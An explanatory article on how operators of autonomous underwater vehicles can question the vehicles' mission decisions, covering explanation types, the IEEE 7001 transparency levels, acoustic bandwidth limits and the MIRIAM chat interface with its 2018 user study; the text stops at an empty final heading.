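# How operators can question autonomous underwater vehicles about their mission decisions

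## Underwater missions and the questions operators ask

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an untethered robot submarine that carries out a mission without continuous human control, unlike a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), which a pilot steers through a cable. Organisations use AUVs to explore and map the seabed, inspect pipelines, and look more closely at objects found on an earlier pass. The operator sets the mission beforehand, supervises it from a ship or from shore, and can interrupt or abort it. The Heriot-Watt University thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* lists three reasons this supervision is hard: nobody watches the vehicle directly, the link to it carries little data, and the people in charge often have a limited technical understanding of its software.

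Operators traditionally define a mission as a list of waypoints, positions that the vehicle visits in a fixed order. They then know roughly where the vehicle should be at any time, and a departure from the list suggests trouble. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* that this approach no longer suits complex missions, because nobody can know in advance everything that might happen during them. Operators can instead assign objectives, such as surveying an area or revisiting a target, and let the autonomy software choose the vehicle's actions. The software does this by switching between behaviours, which are modes of action such as transit, survey or obstacle avoidance.

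In one example, a vehicle finishes surveying an area and sets off for the next waypoint. On the way, the software may start a GPS behaviour, which suspends the transit and keeps the vehicle at the surface until it receives a new position. The transit then resumes. Each step is simple, but the operator no longer knows before launch what order the steps will happen in.

When an AUV breaks off a survey and climbs, it may be going up for a GPS fix, since satellite signals do not reach a submerged vehicle and its estimate of its own position drifts. It may also be moving to a shallower depth that the plan prescribes for transit, or something may have failed. In each case the operator's display shows the same decreasing depth reading, and the operator must decide whether to abort. Experience is of limited help. Gavriilidis and colleagues point out that an experienced operator could think of several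 reasons for such a switch, while a novice might not be able to guess at one.

Aborting a mission needlessly wastes time at sea. Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, write from the experience of NATO's maritime research centre that the bottleneck in many sea trials is the time people need to work out what state the system is in, what caused a problem, and whether to continue, stop or change the mission. According to Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, even valid behaviour can confuse operators, leading them to abort missions and form inaccurate ideas of the system.

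Operators can also miss faults that matter. Celi and colleagues describe many faults as ambiguous rather than catastrophic: a payload program restarts, the acoustic link gets worse, or the sonar that measures speed over the seabed occasionally loses the bottom. Each is manageable alone, but together they can undermine the vehicle's navigation. An operator who acts on none of them may recover a survey with unreliable positions, or may lose the vehicle. It is unclear how often operators abort needlessly or miss faults, because these practitioners' accounts include no counts of either.

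An explanation of why the vehicle climbed helps the operator decide whether to abort. Let *p* be the probability that the climb signals a fault, *A* the loss from a needless abort and *M* the loss from missing a fault. Aborting has the lower expected loss when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or *p* > *A*/(*A* + *M*). If missing a fault is twenty times as bad as a needless abort (an invented figure), the threshold is just under 5%. An operator who cannot get the probability of a fault below that should abort, and will usually find afterwards that nothing was wrong. A good explanation moves the operator's estimate of *p* to the correct side of the threshold. An explanation that wrongly attributes the effects of a failing thruster to a GPS fix moves it to the wrong side, leaving the operator worse off than with no explanation.

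### Awareness, mental models and trust

Situation awareness is one of three concepts researchers use to describe the operator's side of this problem. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. With the climbing AUV, the operator perceives that the depth is decreasing and the survey has stopped, understands that the vehicle needs a position fix, and expects it to surface, wait for the fix and return to the same survey line. If the vehicle is still on the surface much later, the operator can recognize that as a warning.

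Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* that ROV operators often have low situation awareness and a high workload, which reduces safety. ROV operators have a cable to their vehicle, which AUV operators lack. Supervisors of autonomous ships are closer to the AUV case, since they monitor a system and step in when it creates a high risk. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) calls for these supervisors to be aware of the system as well as the scene around the ship.

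A mental model is a person's understanding of what a system does and how it works. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes functional models, which cover what the robot does, from structural models, which cover how it works. An operator with a functional model might know that the vehicle usually surfaces for a position fix at the start of a survey. A structural model would include the conditions that trigger a fix and the mission settings that prevent one. A functional model is enough as long as missions resemble earlier ones. When a vehicle skips its usual fix, only an operator with some structural knowledge can tell whether a setting or a failure was the cause.

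Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. An AUV might deserve a good deal of trust while its speed sonar is tracking the seabed reliably and much less after an hour of interruptions, and a calibrated operator's confidence would fall accordingly. More trust is therefore not always better. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues note that people tend to trust remote robots less than robots in the same room. But people can also trust a system too much. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite an experiment in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model.

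### Five kinds of question

The operator watching the climb can ask about it in several ways, and the answers draw on different information.

An answer to "What is the vehicle doing?" should give the active behaviour, the objective it serves and the progress so far. A status message can supply all of this, but the answer should also give the time of that message, because the latest report may already be old if the acoustic link is slow. MIRIAM, the chat interface that Chiyah Garcia and colleagues built to run alongside SeeByte's software, responds with the current objective and the estimated minutes remaining.

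An operator who asks "Why is it climbing?" wants a cause, which a list of positions and depths does not contain. The explainer needs either a record of the condition that triggered the behaviour or a model of which conditions trigger which behaviours. Gavriilidis and colleagues (2023) usually include the behaviour's name, its purpose, and what activated it in such an answer. They treat the reason for a change of plan, such as an obstacle across the route, as a separate type of explanation.

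A why-not question is about an expected action that did not happen, such as a GPS fix that the operator has been waiting for. Because there is no event to look up, the explainer has to know the conditions for the action and find the one that blocked it. In one MIRIAM exchange, the vehicle did not have permission for fixes on that leg of the mission. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) considers why-not questions about future actions, such as "why can't you go there?", and proposes answering them with a dry run. The explainer passes the instruction to the decision-making component, which evaluates it and reports what prevents it. The paper's example is a wheeled rover in a nuclear waste store that must keep its distance from the drums. For an AUV, the obstacle might be an exclusion zone. Stored records are enough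 to explain past actions, but a dry run will probably require changes to the decision software, and the three authors had not yet implemented their design.

Operators often have a particular alternative in mind when they question a decision, such as why the vehicle went to waypoint C rather than B. The answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation. In the rover example, it draws on a sensor reading, the conclusion that an obstacle lay on the way to B, and the rule against collisions. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the alternative to filter out every reason that the two courses of action share. His toy agent needs a staff card to fetch coffee. The full explanation of why it got its own card contains six reasons, but the explanation of why it got its own card rather than a colleague's contains only two: its own card was available, and it preferred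 to use that one. To filter reasons this way, the explainer must know which options were open when the courses diverged and why the software ranked one above the other. Shortening explanations is worth some effort, because Winikoff found evidence in a study with people that a full explanation was sometimes worse than none.

The question "What if the battery were half as full?" concerns something hypothetical, whereas a contrastive question, in Winikoff's distinction, concerns something the agent did. A counterfactual explanation answers it by stating what would have happened had some condition been different. Logs cannot supply that answer, so the explainer needs a model of the autonomy software that it can run on altered inputs, and the answer is only as good as the model. The operator learns how the vehicle would act in situations that have not arisen yet, which is most of what a structural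 mental model consists of.

The best data on which of these questions people most want to ask come from household robots. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 online participants short videos and written reports of robots doing chores and collected 1,893 questions. The largest category, at 21.4%, was about details of how the robot carried out the task. Participants gave the highest importance ratings to questions about hypothetical scenarios and about how the robot makes sure it acts correctly. Why-questions, the main focus of research on explanation, had the second-lowest average rating. Novices asked more about simple facts, while people with experience of robots asked more about difficult situations and decision-making.

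The ranking may not carry over to AUV operators, because none of these participants was responsible for an expensive machine they couldn't see. An operator has much more need to ask what the vehicle is doing than someone who has just watched a robot fold laundry. Still, the study is a reason not to treat "why?" as the only question worth answering.

### Mission decisions and neural networks

Much of the work on explainable AI concerns machine-learning models, such as why a network assigned a particular label to an image. Winikoff contrasts this "data-driven" work with a smaller "goal-driven" literature, which explains the choices of agents that pursue objectives. Most questions about AUV missions call for goal-driven explanations. Luckcuck and colleagues build this distinction into their design by using explicit logical rules for high-level decisions and neural networks only for narrower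 functions such as classifying camera images.

If a vehicle swerves because its sonar classifier reported an obstacle, "It turned to avoid an obstacle" fully explains the mission decision. Finding out whether there was an obstacle, and which features of the sonar image led the classifier to report one, requires other methods. A mission explanation can therefore accurately describe the software's reasoning even when the detection was false. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest attaching a picture of the supposed obstacle for the operator to check, though sending one is easier in a waste store than over an acoustic link.

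The right level also depends on who is asking. A working group in the seminar report by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, defines an explanation as something that makes a representative member of its target group understand the thing in question. Its example is a car navigation system that leaves the motorway for no visible reason. An engineer can understand the detour from the raw log of traffic messages, but the average driver cannot.

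### What IEEE 7001 requires for users

IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems published by the engineering body IEEE (2022), turns some of these questions into requirements. It is based on the principle that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. It sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users and accident investigators. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote the levels for users from the August 2021 draft and report no significant changes in the published text that affect their work. The right-hand column of the table adds underwater examples.

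| Level | Requirement for users | Possible AUV equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | A position on a chart |
| 1 | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation | A manual that covers when the vehicle surfaces |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator with GPS fixes and obstacles |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the most recent activity | An answer to "why did it just climb?" |
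| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation | An answer to "what would it do if it met an obstacle here?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A commentary that is fuller for a novice |

Winfield and colleagues, who belonged to the group that drafted the standard, describe levels 3 and 4 for robots as functions that answer "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?" In 2021 they judged both to be beyond the state of the art in robotics, though they cited the MIRIAM work as an example of level 3. Helen Hastie of Heriot-Watt co-authored both their paper and the MIRIAM paper. Neither level explicitly covers why-not or contrastive questions.

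The standard is also easier to satisfy than the table suggests. In the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so an AUV with a decent manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading. It is also unclear whether these levels are meant for AUV operators. The wording that Schor and colleagues quote is for non-experts, including people who work with a system every day, yet the standard also lists operators among the "designers" it addresses. When Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers about levels 1 to 3, only four found the level they were shown appropriate without conditions, and one wondered how detailed an explanation should be. The interviews used credit scoring and video moderation as scenarios, not underwater missions.

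The scale for accident investigators may be the more demanding one for AUVs. Level 4 requires a log of the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions, which is also what a why-question needs. Winfield and colleagues note that recording those reasons requires access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's ordinary software interface would not normally provide.

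## What the vehicle reports and what the explainer can know

An explainer can use only the data it receives. A submerged AUV can send short acoustic messages, and at the surface it can use radio, usually Wi-Fi. After recovery, the operator can download the vehicle's full log. An answer to "why did it climb?" may therefore be vague during the mission and become precise only after the log is downloaded.

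### Acoustic messages

Sound is the only practical way to send data over long distances under water, because seawater quickly absorbs radio waves. The survey *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives acoustic data rates of tens to hundreds of bits per second at the lowest frequencies, and kilobits per second at the medium frequencies that reach a few kilometres. Some current field modems are slow even by these standards. Those in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) send 100 bits per second and need about five seconds between transmissions. Those in *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) send 1,000 bits per second in packets of up to 200 bytes, over distances of up to 5.5 km.

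Communication depends on conditions as much as on hardware. *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks* (Schneider and Schmidt, 2010) describes a system used in sea trials in 2008 and 2009. In good conditions, its modems delivered between about 20 and 2,000 bits per second, depending on the signalling method. In water about 20 metres deep, communication sometimes failed for tens of minutes.

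Many messages never arrive. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports a test off the Italian coast in November 2025 in which one AUV sent bursts of 100 packets to another. The receiver picked up 78 at a distance of 265 metres, but only 9 at 960 metres and 15 at 1,030 metres. When both vehicles moved to a depth that should have carried sound better, the count rose slightly at the two longer distances, to 15 at 960 metres and 17 at 1,030 metres, but fell to 35 at 265 metres. Reception also depended on which way the vehicles faced, which the team did not control, so these counts are a poor guide to what another mission should expect at the same distances. Delay was a smaller problem, since a packet took about 1.5 seconds to cover 960 metres, including processing.

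With so little capacity, designers have to decide field by field what a message will contain. Schneider and Schmidt's standard status message packs 20 fields into 26 bytes, including position, speed, orientation and the state of the autonomy software. Their coding scheme gives each number only the bits that its range and precision require:

bits = ⌈log₂((max − min) × 10^d + 2)⌉

Here *d* is the number of decimal places, and the brackets mean rounding up. The count inside the logarithm covers every permitted value plus one code for "no value". A field that picks from a list of *n* options takes ⌈log₂(*n* + 1)⌉ bits. With invented ranges, the main facts about a climbing AUV would need 67 bits, or nine bytes:

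| Field | Range and precision | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0 to 200 m, to 0.1 m | 11 |
| Distance east of a reference point | −10 to 10 km, to 1 m | 15 |
| Distance north of it | −10 to 10 km, to 1 m | 15 |
| Heading | 0 to 359°, to 1° | 9 |
| Battery | 0 to 100%, to 1% | 7 |
| Active behaviour | One of 15 | 4 |
| Reason for the last switch | One of 63 | 6 |

The reason takes only six bits because the vehicle sends a number and software at the operator's end looks up the wording. Sent as text at eight bits per character, "surfacing for GPS fix" would take 168 of the 208 bits in a 26-byte message. Vehicles can report their reasons by number as long as someone lists the possible reasons before launch and installs the same list at both ends.

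A 200-byte packet has room for seven of the 26-byte messages, or 140 fields. At 1,000 bits per second it takes about 1.9 seconds to send, including a 0.3-second preamble. Answers get old mainly because of the interval between reports and the reports that go missing. Suppose that a vehicle reports every *T* seconds, that each report arrives with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that delivery takes *d* seconds. At a random moment, the average age of the latest report is then:

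average age = d + T(2 − p) / (2p)

With one report a minute and the 78% reception at 265 metres, the latest report received is on average about 47 seconds old, plus the delivery time. With the 9% reception at 960 metres, the average age is more than ten and a half minutes, and a vehicle moving at 2.5 knots travels about 800 metres in that time. Real losses tend to come in runs, which raises the average age further.

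Status reports also compete with other messages. Schneider and Schmidt's software calculates a priority for each type of message, *V*(*t* − *τ*)/*L*, and sends the type with the highest priority. *V* is the importance of that type, *t* − *τ* is the time since the vehicle last sent one, and *L* is how long such a message stays useful. For example, a vehicle tracking an object might be able to send one message every ten seconds. If reports about the object are four times as important as status reports and stay useful for as long, the vehicle sends a status report only every 40 to 50 seconds. The priority of status reports rises until one is sent, so the operator is guaranteed to get some, but gets the fewest when the vehicle is busiest.

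A vehicle can shorten its messages by sending only what the operator's computer cannot predict. In *A State Observation Technique for Highly Compressed Source Coding*, Schneider and Schmidt run the same simulation on the vehicle and at the receiving end, so the vehicle sends only the difference between its actual and simulated positions. The operator's display can then show a predicted position between messages, but any answer based on that position should identify it as a prediction.

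### Relaying messages to a control room

An operator beyond the modem's range needs a relay. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of one that let an operator on shore question an AUV through MIRIAM. The AUV, a 2.1-metre IVER-3, surveyed part of a Scottish sea loch while running Neptune, SeeByte's autonomy software. A small uncrewed surface craft picked up the AUV's acoustic messages, and an onboard computer repackaged them and sent them over Wi-Fi to an antenna ashore. Commands took the same route in reverse. The modems had a maximum range of 3.5 km and could send up to 13.9 kilobits per second.

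The trials took six days, spread over about six weeks. By the end, the operator could follow a live mission on SeeTrack, SeeByte's chart display, while typing questions to MIRIAM. MIRIAM could only provide information, so the operator still used SeeTrack for commands such as starting or aborting the mission.

This was MIRIAM's first use with a real vehicle, and it revealed two problems that had not appeared in simulation. Simulated AUVs were always reachable by Wi-Fi, so MIRIAM's code for discovering vehicles could not handle one that was reachable only intermittently and by sound. The real vehicle's messages also had a different format, which affected the GPS position that MIRIAM received, although the mission plan and objectives came through correctly. The format problem is more worrying for an explainer, because a fluent answer can contain a wrong position.

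The trial was a demonstration. Robb and colleagues report no delays or packet losses for the relay, and they did not measure how well the operator understood the mission. They proposed using aircraft as relays but did not fly any. *TriMedium* (2026) includes an aerial relay, but only in a simulator, where an AUV sent its data through a surface gateway and a drone to a receiver ashore. The receiver reconstructed 569 status samples and ten images.

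A relay can only forward messages it receives, so its position matters. Schneider and Schmidt had surface craft follow an AUV at a distance of 100 metres. This made the acoustic path shorter and closer to vertical, which reduces the bending and echoes that destroy packets.

### Building a mission record

MIRIAM regularly requests mission and vehicle data from Neptune and stores them in a database. When an operator types a question, it converts the question into a database query and puts the result into a sentence. The quality of the answer therefore depends on what the database contains. Here is an invented record of a climbing AUV that reports once a minute:

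| Measured | Received | Depth | Behaviour | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | 10:02:03 | 30 m | Survey | Area 1, 40% complete |
| 10:03:00 | 10:03:03 | 30 m | Survey | Area 1, 42% complete |
| 10:06:00 | 10:06:03 | 4 m | GPS fix | Area 1, 43% complete |

The messages from 10:04 and 10:05 never arrived. If the operator asks at 10:05:40 what the vehicle is doing, a good answer is that it was surveying at 30 metres at 10:03 and that two reports are overdue. "It is surveying at 30 metres" would be false. Once the 10:06 message arrives, the explainer can add that the climb began after 10:03. It can also name the active behaviour, but the record doesn't show what triggered it. The separate column for measurement time matters because a relay may deliver a message late.

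Gaps in the record are especially a problem for why-not questions. During a 20-minute outage, a vehicle could surface, get a GPS fix and dive again. The record would contain no fix, and an explainer that treated the record as complete might give a convincing reason why the vehicle didn't get one, even though it did.

### Explaining a mission after recovery

The full log fills many of these gaps. Cosimo and colleagues used their vehicles' onboard logs to reconstruct each trial, matching messages to the navigation and control data from the same moments. They could then attribute a silence after one command to the time the receiving vehicle needed to change depth and settle.

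A log of this kind is too long for most operators to read. Johnson's (2011) Heriot-Watt thesis on narrative debriefs, *The Design and Implementation of a System for the Automatic Generation*, describes a system that converts logs into a spoken account to accompany a 3D replay. The missions were simulated, and the logs included changes in each vehicle's beliefs, goals and intentions as well as its movements. The system first links events that caused or contributed to one another, and connects them to the goals they served. It then groups and simplifies them. To order the events, it treats them as stops and searches for the shortest route through them all, a version of the travelling salesman problem. The search favours routes that keep causally linked events together without too many large jumps in time. Finally, the system adds background facts, such as what a vehicle's equipment can do,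 and leaves out those the listener has already heard.

In one debrief, a vehicle sets off to destroy a mine. The narrator then announces a jump back of 24 seconds and follows another vehicle as it lifts a piece of seabed equipment for inspection. This makes each strand easier to follow, but events can be reported in the wrong order. In the same debrief, the narrator says that a vehicle has finished examining an object, and only fourteen statements later says that its camera had found a mine there.

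Johnson tested the debriefs in three small experiments. Twelve people compared the narrative with a chronological account, and six compared it with a user-controlled replay modelled on SeeTrack. Five AUV experts each saw either the narrative or the replay for a more complicated mission. Everyone watched a short animated film before answering questions, so that they had to rely on long-term memory.

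Recall was the most encouraging result. People who saw the narrative recalled an average of 10.6 out of 11 key facts about a mission to inspect and repair offshore equipment, compared with 8.3 for the chronological account and 8.0 for the replay. But these averages come from only nine, six and three people. One person in the chronological group recalled two facts, and without that person the group's average would have been 9.6.

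The other measures were mixed. Seven of the twelve people in the first experiment preferred the narrative, but they paused longer between its statements, about 3.3 seconds compared with 1.8. Johnson had expected shorter pauses and thought people were probably reading the extra text on the screen. The only significant difference in their ratings was that the chronological account made the order of events clearer. In the second experiment, preferences split evenly, and three of the six participants disliked having no control over the narrative. Across both missions, the narrative's advantage in making causes and intentions clear became statistically significant only after Johnson excluded two of the six.

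Operators' distrust of AUVs was one reason for the project, but none of the seven statements that participants rated was about trust. The experiments provide some evidence that a narrative helps people understand a finished mission, but no evidence about its effect on trust or on awareness while a mission is running.

REGIME, a later report generator from Heriot-Watt, works with noisy data from real vehicles. *A Prototype for AUV Post-mission Debrief Generation from Metadata* (Wang and Hastie, 2015) describes the first version. The program divides the vehicle's track into straight lines and turns, then combines these into larger patterns such as the parallel rows of a survey or the loops around a revisited target. An alignment algorithm matches the resulting list of events to the mission plan. Separate modules report on planned events, unplanned events, aborts and errors. One sample debrief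 reports that navigation errors may have left gaps in the survey data, and another that a mission ended early because of a time-out.

For 215 real missions, this version identified every event correctly in 72% of cases. Hastie, Liu and colleagues, in *Talking Autonomous Vehicles*, raised the figure to 78.6%. They also measured accuracy across individual events:

accuracy = 1 − (S + D + I) / N

*S* is the number of events that the software misclassified, *D* the number it missed, *I* the number it reported that did not happen, and *N* the true number of events. The result was 79.4%. A second set of 28 real missions gave 100%, but the researchers had tuned the rules on that set. So even with the complete log, more than a fifth of the 215 debriefs would have started from a faulty list of events.

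Johnson's system can explain why a vehicle acted because the logs include the vehicle's goals and intentions. REGIME infers what happened from the shape of the vehicle's track, and can give a reason only where the log contains one, as it does for the time-out.

REGIME can also report during a mission, using data from the acoustic link, but its evaluation assumed that the link was working. Fifteen AUV engineers and operators saw its live reports, either alone or with a map. The most common trust rating in both groups was 4 out of 5. The groups were too small for statistical tests, and there was no comparison group without the reports. Some participants asked to know where the information came from, which is a sensible request because the source could be a recent message, an old one or an inference. In *Trust Triggers for Multimodal Command and Control Interfaces*, Hastie, Liu and Patron also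 compared text alone with a combined interface, and found that perceived trust was related to how clear a user's mental model was.

### Explainers ashore and on board

An explainer ashore has plenty of power and can draw on other sources, such as reports from other vehicles or the positions of nearby ships. During an outage, it can still answer from the vehicle's last report. But it cannot access onboard data that the vehicle did not send.

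An explainer on board can read every sensor and, if the software exposes them, the conditions behind each decision. The difficulty is getting the question to the vehicle and the answer back. If each message arrives with probability *p*, a single exchange succeeds with probability *p*². That is 61% at the 78% reception rate measured at 265 metres, and less than 1% at the 9% rate measured at 960 metres. Repeating messages helps, and in the Italian trials the lead vehicle repeated its depth-change command every five seconds.

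Long answers also take time and energy to send. At 100 bits per second, 200 characters of text take 16 seconds. The 30-watt transmitter on the 100-bit modems uses 480 joules in that time, about as much as a 10-watt lamp uses in 48 seconds. The lost time on the link probably matters more, since the same number of bits would carry seven status messages. Running the explainer also uses power, especially if it is a language model.

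A practical compromise is for software on board to identify the reason and send its six-bit code with the next status message, and for software ashore to turn the code into a sentence. The operator gets the vehicle's own record of the cause without asking, but only for reasons the designers listed.

When data are missing, the two explainers can justify different answers:

| What is missing | What an explainer ashore can say | What an explainer on board can say |
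|---|---|---|
| All messages for ten minutes | The last reported state and its time, with any current position marked as a prediction | The current state, but only once a message gets through |
| A value for depth | No valid depth arrived | Whether the sensor failed or the value was outside the permitted range |
| The trigger for a climb | The active behaviour and its possible triggers | The trigger, if the software recorded it |
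| Any sign of a GPS fix | No report of a fix has arrived, but one may have taken place | Whether a fix took place and, if not, what prevented it, if the software recorded that |

The depth is missing because Schneider and Schmidt's coding scheme uses the same code for an absent value and one outside the permitted range. A failed sensor and a vehicle that has gone too deep would look identical from shore, though the operator should respond to them very differently. A confidence label on either explanation would not help unless the explainer had other evidence for it.

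An explainer on board also lacks some information. Once submerged, the vehicles in the Italian trials had no absolute position and did not correct for drift, so Cosimo and colleagues could give only the distance between the vehicles at the start of each trial. An explainer on either vehicle could have reported the position its navigation software estimated, but not how far the current had carried it.

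After the vehicle is recovered, its full log may contradict an answer the operator acted on during the mission. The mission record should keep each live answer with the messages that supported it. Otherwise, an investigator who has only the corrected account may blame the operator for ignoring facts that had not yet reached the ship.

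## Turning a typed question into an answer

MIRIAM's chat panel appears beside SeeTrack's map on the operator's screen. The first versions, from 2017 and 2018, could report what a vehicle was doing and warn of faults, but could not explain why it had changed course. Later versions give reasons using the same kind of parser, database and sentence templates, so explanations can go wrong in all the ways that status reports can.

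### SeeTrack and Neptune

SeeTrack is a commercial product that shows a map and a table of vehicle status. Neptune runs on a second onboard computer that directs the vehicle's own control system. To plan a mission, the operator enters objectives in SeeTrack. The software then calculates a track for each vehicle and draws it on the map. The operator can accept this plan or move objectives between vehicles before uploading it.

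A vehicle's planned track is only provisional, as Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues explain in *Keep Me in the Loop* (2018). If the currents change, the vehicle may take on a different objective from the planned one. It may also gain a new objective if its sensors find something worth investigating. A vehicle working on an objective can create a temporary exclusion zone. A vehicle that leaves its planned track may therefore be working as intended.

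### One question, stage by stage

MIRIAM fills its database from the mission plan, the vehicle status from Neptune, and the reports that REGIME generates (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, *MIRIAM*, 2017). The table below follows one question through the system. The question and reply come from a sample conversation in Robb and colleagues' paper, but the notation between them is invented.

| Stage | Result |
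|---|---|
| The operator types a question | What is the progress of the survey? |
| The parser extracts its meaning | request(progress, objective = Survey0) |
| The interaction manager chooses a response | Look up the latest progress value for Survey0 |
| The database returns a value | 20% |
| The interaction manager passes on the content | inform(progress, objective = Survey0, value = 20) |
| The template turns it into a sentence | The vehicle has completed 20% of Survey0 |

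The parser is rule-based. The 2017 version combined a custom program with AIML, a markup language in which programmers pair word patterns with responses. One rule might match "what is the progress of" followed by the name of an objective, and another might match "how far along is". Both would produce the same meaning representation, so the later stages need one rule for each kind of request instead of one for each wording. MIRIAM takes names that differ between missions, such as "auv1" and "Survey0", from the mission data, so programmers don't have to add them to its dictionary every time.

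The interaction manager, also a set of rules, then chooses a dialogue act. In linguistics, a dialogue act is what an utterance does, such as asking for information, giving it, raising an alert or greeting someone. Robb and colleagues adapted their list of acts from an international standard. The sample mission has only one survey area, so "the survey" must mean Survey0. If there were two, the right act would be to ask for clarification.

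The database supplies the number and the objective that fill the gaps in the template. Naming the objective lets the operator notice if the parser picked the wrong one. But the reply leaves out the time of the measurement, which the operator needs when reports are late or missing. The records have time stamps, so adding "as of 16:02" would be a small change.

### Follow-up questions

People rarely repeat themselves in full when they type. An operator who has asked "Where is Vehicle0?" may go on to ask "What is its estimated time to completion?", and MIRIAM has to replace "its" with the vehicle from the previous question. "What about vehicle1?" requires the opposite. If the previous question was about the battery level of vehicle0, the system keeps the request for a battery level and changes the vehicle:

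request(battery, vehicle = vehicle0) → request(battery, vehicle = vehicle1)

To do either, MIRIAM has to keep the previous meaning representation, because the new words alone don't contain enough information. This is easy to get wrong when several vehicles are at work. Suppose the operator asks about vehicle0, an alert about vehicle1 appears, and the operator then asks where "it" is. The operator could mean either vehicle. Robb and colleagues expected complex missions to need conversations with several threads, which the operator could leave and come back to.

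One of their sample replies, "The battery level is 62 percent," doesn't name the vehicle. That is fine when there is only one, but after "What about vehicle1?" the operator can't tell from the reply which vehicle's battery the system looked up, so a mistake could go unnoticed.

### Alerts and reminders

MIRIAM also sends unprompted messages. In the sample conversation, it reports that the vehicle is in transit to the survey area, that it has arrived, and later that its battery has fallen below 50%. Other alerts cover faults and changes of objective. MIRIAM ranks alerts by importance and pins the critical ones so that they stay visible as the conversation scrolls. Operators can also set reminders, for example to ask maintenance to check the battery.

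Producing an alert takes fewer steps than answering a question, because there is no question to parse. When new data arrive, the software uses a rule to identify whether they matter and, if so, a template to write the alert. The published examples all depend on a message arriving. A vehicle that has gone silent would also warrant an alert, but to detect the silence the software would have to track when each report was due.

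### Why the wording is fixed

Programs that learn to write from examples existed in 2018 and could have varied MIRIAM's sentences, but *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) reports that the customers preferred to avoid that variation. They included the military and energy-sector technicians, whose standard vocabulary and procedures suit formulaic sentences. The project's funders, including the UK Ministry of Defence, also required standardised expressions that conformed to operating procedures.

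Customers' preference for fixed wording makes sense for people who supervise expensive equipment. An operator who has read the same sentence fifty times needs to look only at the number, and can take a change of wording as a sign that something else has changed. Developers can check every template before a mission, and a template cannot add a claim that its author did not write. The case for templates rests on how they work and on the developers' report of what customers wanted. Neither paper compares operators' performance with fixed and varied wording.

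### The 2018 situation-awareness study

Robb and colleagues tested MIRIAM on 16 SeeByte employees, 14 men and 2 women aged 25 to 40, who had all worked on developing the SeeTrack interface. They chose experts because novices, unfamiliar with the map, might have turned to chat for that reason alone. Experts are scarce, so the researchers gave everyone the same task and looked for correlations rather than running an experiment with separate conditions.

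Each participant watched a recording of a simulated mission with one AUV in SeeTrack, played at eight times normal speed. MIRIAM was available throughout, and the researchers synchronised its database access with the video so that its answers fitted the moment on the screen. The experimenter paused the mission at set points to ask a total of eight questions aloud. Some tested perception, such as where the vehicle was, and others tested comprehension or projection, such as whether the battery would last to the recovery point. A participant's awareness score was the percentage of correct answers, with "don't know" counted as wrong. After each answer, participants said whether they had got it from chat, SeeTrack or both.

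| Measure | Mean | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness score | 85.2% | 62.5% to 100% |
| Answers that used chat, out of 8 | 6.3 | 4 to 8 |
| Answers that used SeeTrack, out of 8 | 3.9 | 2 to 6 |
| Typed queries that MIRIAM answered properly | 79% | 58% to 100% |
| Usability of chat and SeeTrack together, out of 100 | 75.6 | 47.5 to 97.5 |
| Satisfaction with chat alone, out of 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 to 4.1 |

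An answer that used both sources counts in both rows. If every answer had a source, on average about four of the eight came from chat alone, fewer than two from SeeTrack alone and about two from both. The difference between chat and map use was statistically significant, and it surprised the researchers because these people had helped to build the map interface.

Participants who used chat more also had higher awareness scores. To see whether this merely reflected how people prefer to take in information, Robb and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures preferences for pictures, for spatial diagrams and for words. Only the spatial score mattered. People with a stronger preference for diagrams used chat less (a correlation of −0.56) and had lower awareness (−0.51). A partial correlation removes the influence of such a third factor:

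partial correlation = (r_ca − r_cs × r_as) / √((1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_as²))

Here *c* is chat use, *a* is awareness, *s* is the spatial score, and each *r* is the simple correlation between two of them. The result was 0.72. Solving the formula for the simple correlation between chat use and awareness gives about 0.80, so the preference for diagrams accounts for only a little of the relationship. But with 16 people the estimate is imprecise, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 0.9.

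The partial correlation between SeeTrack use and awareness was −0.58. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because a participant who got an answer from only one source added to that source's count and not the other's. The two counts therefore tend to move in opposite directions whatever the cause.

### Failed queries and complaints

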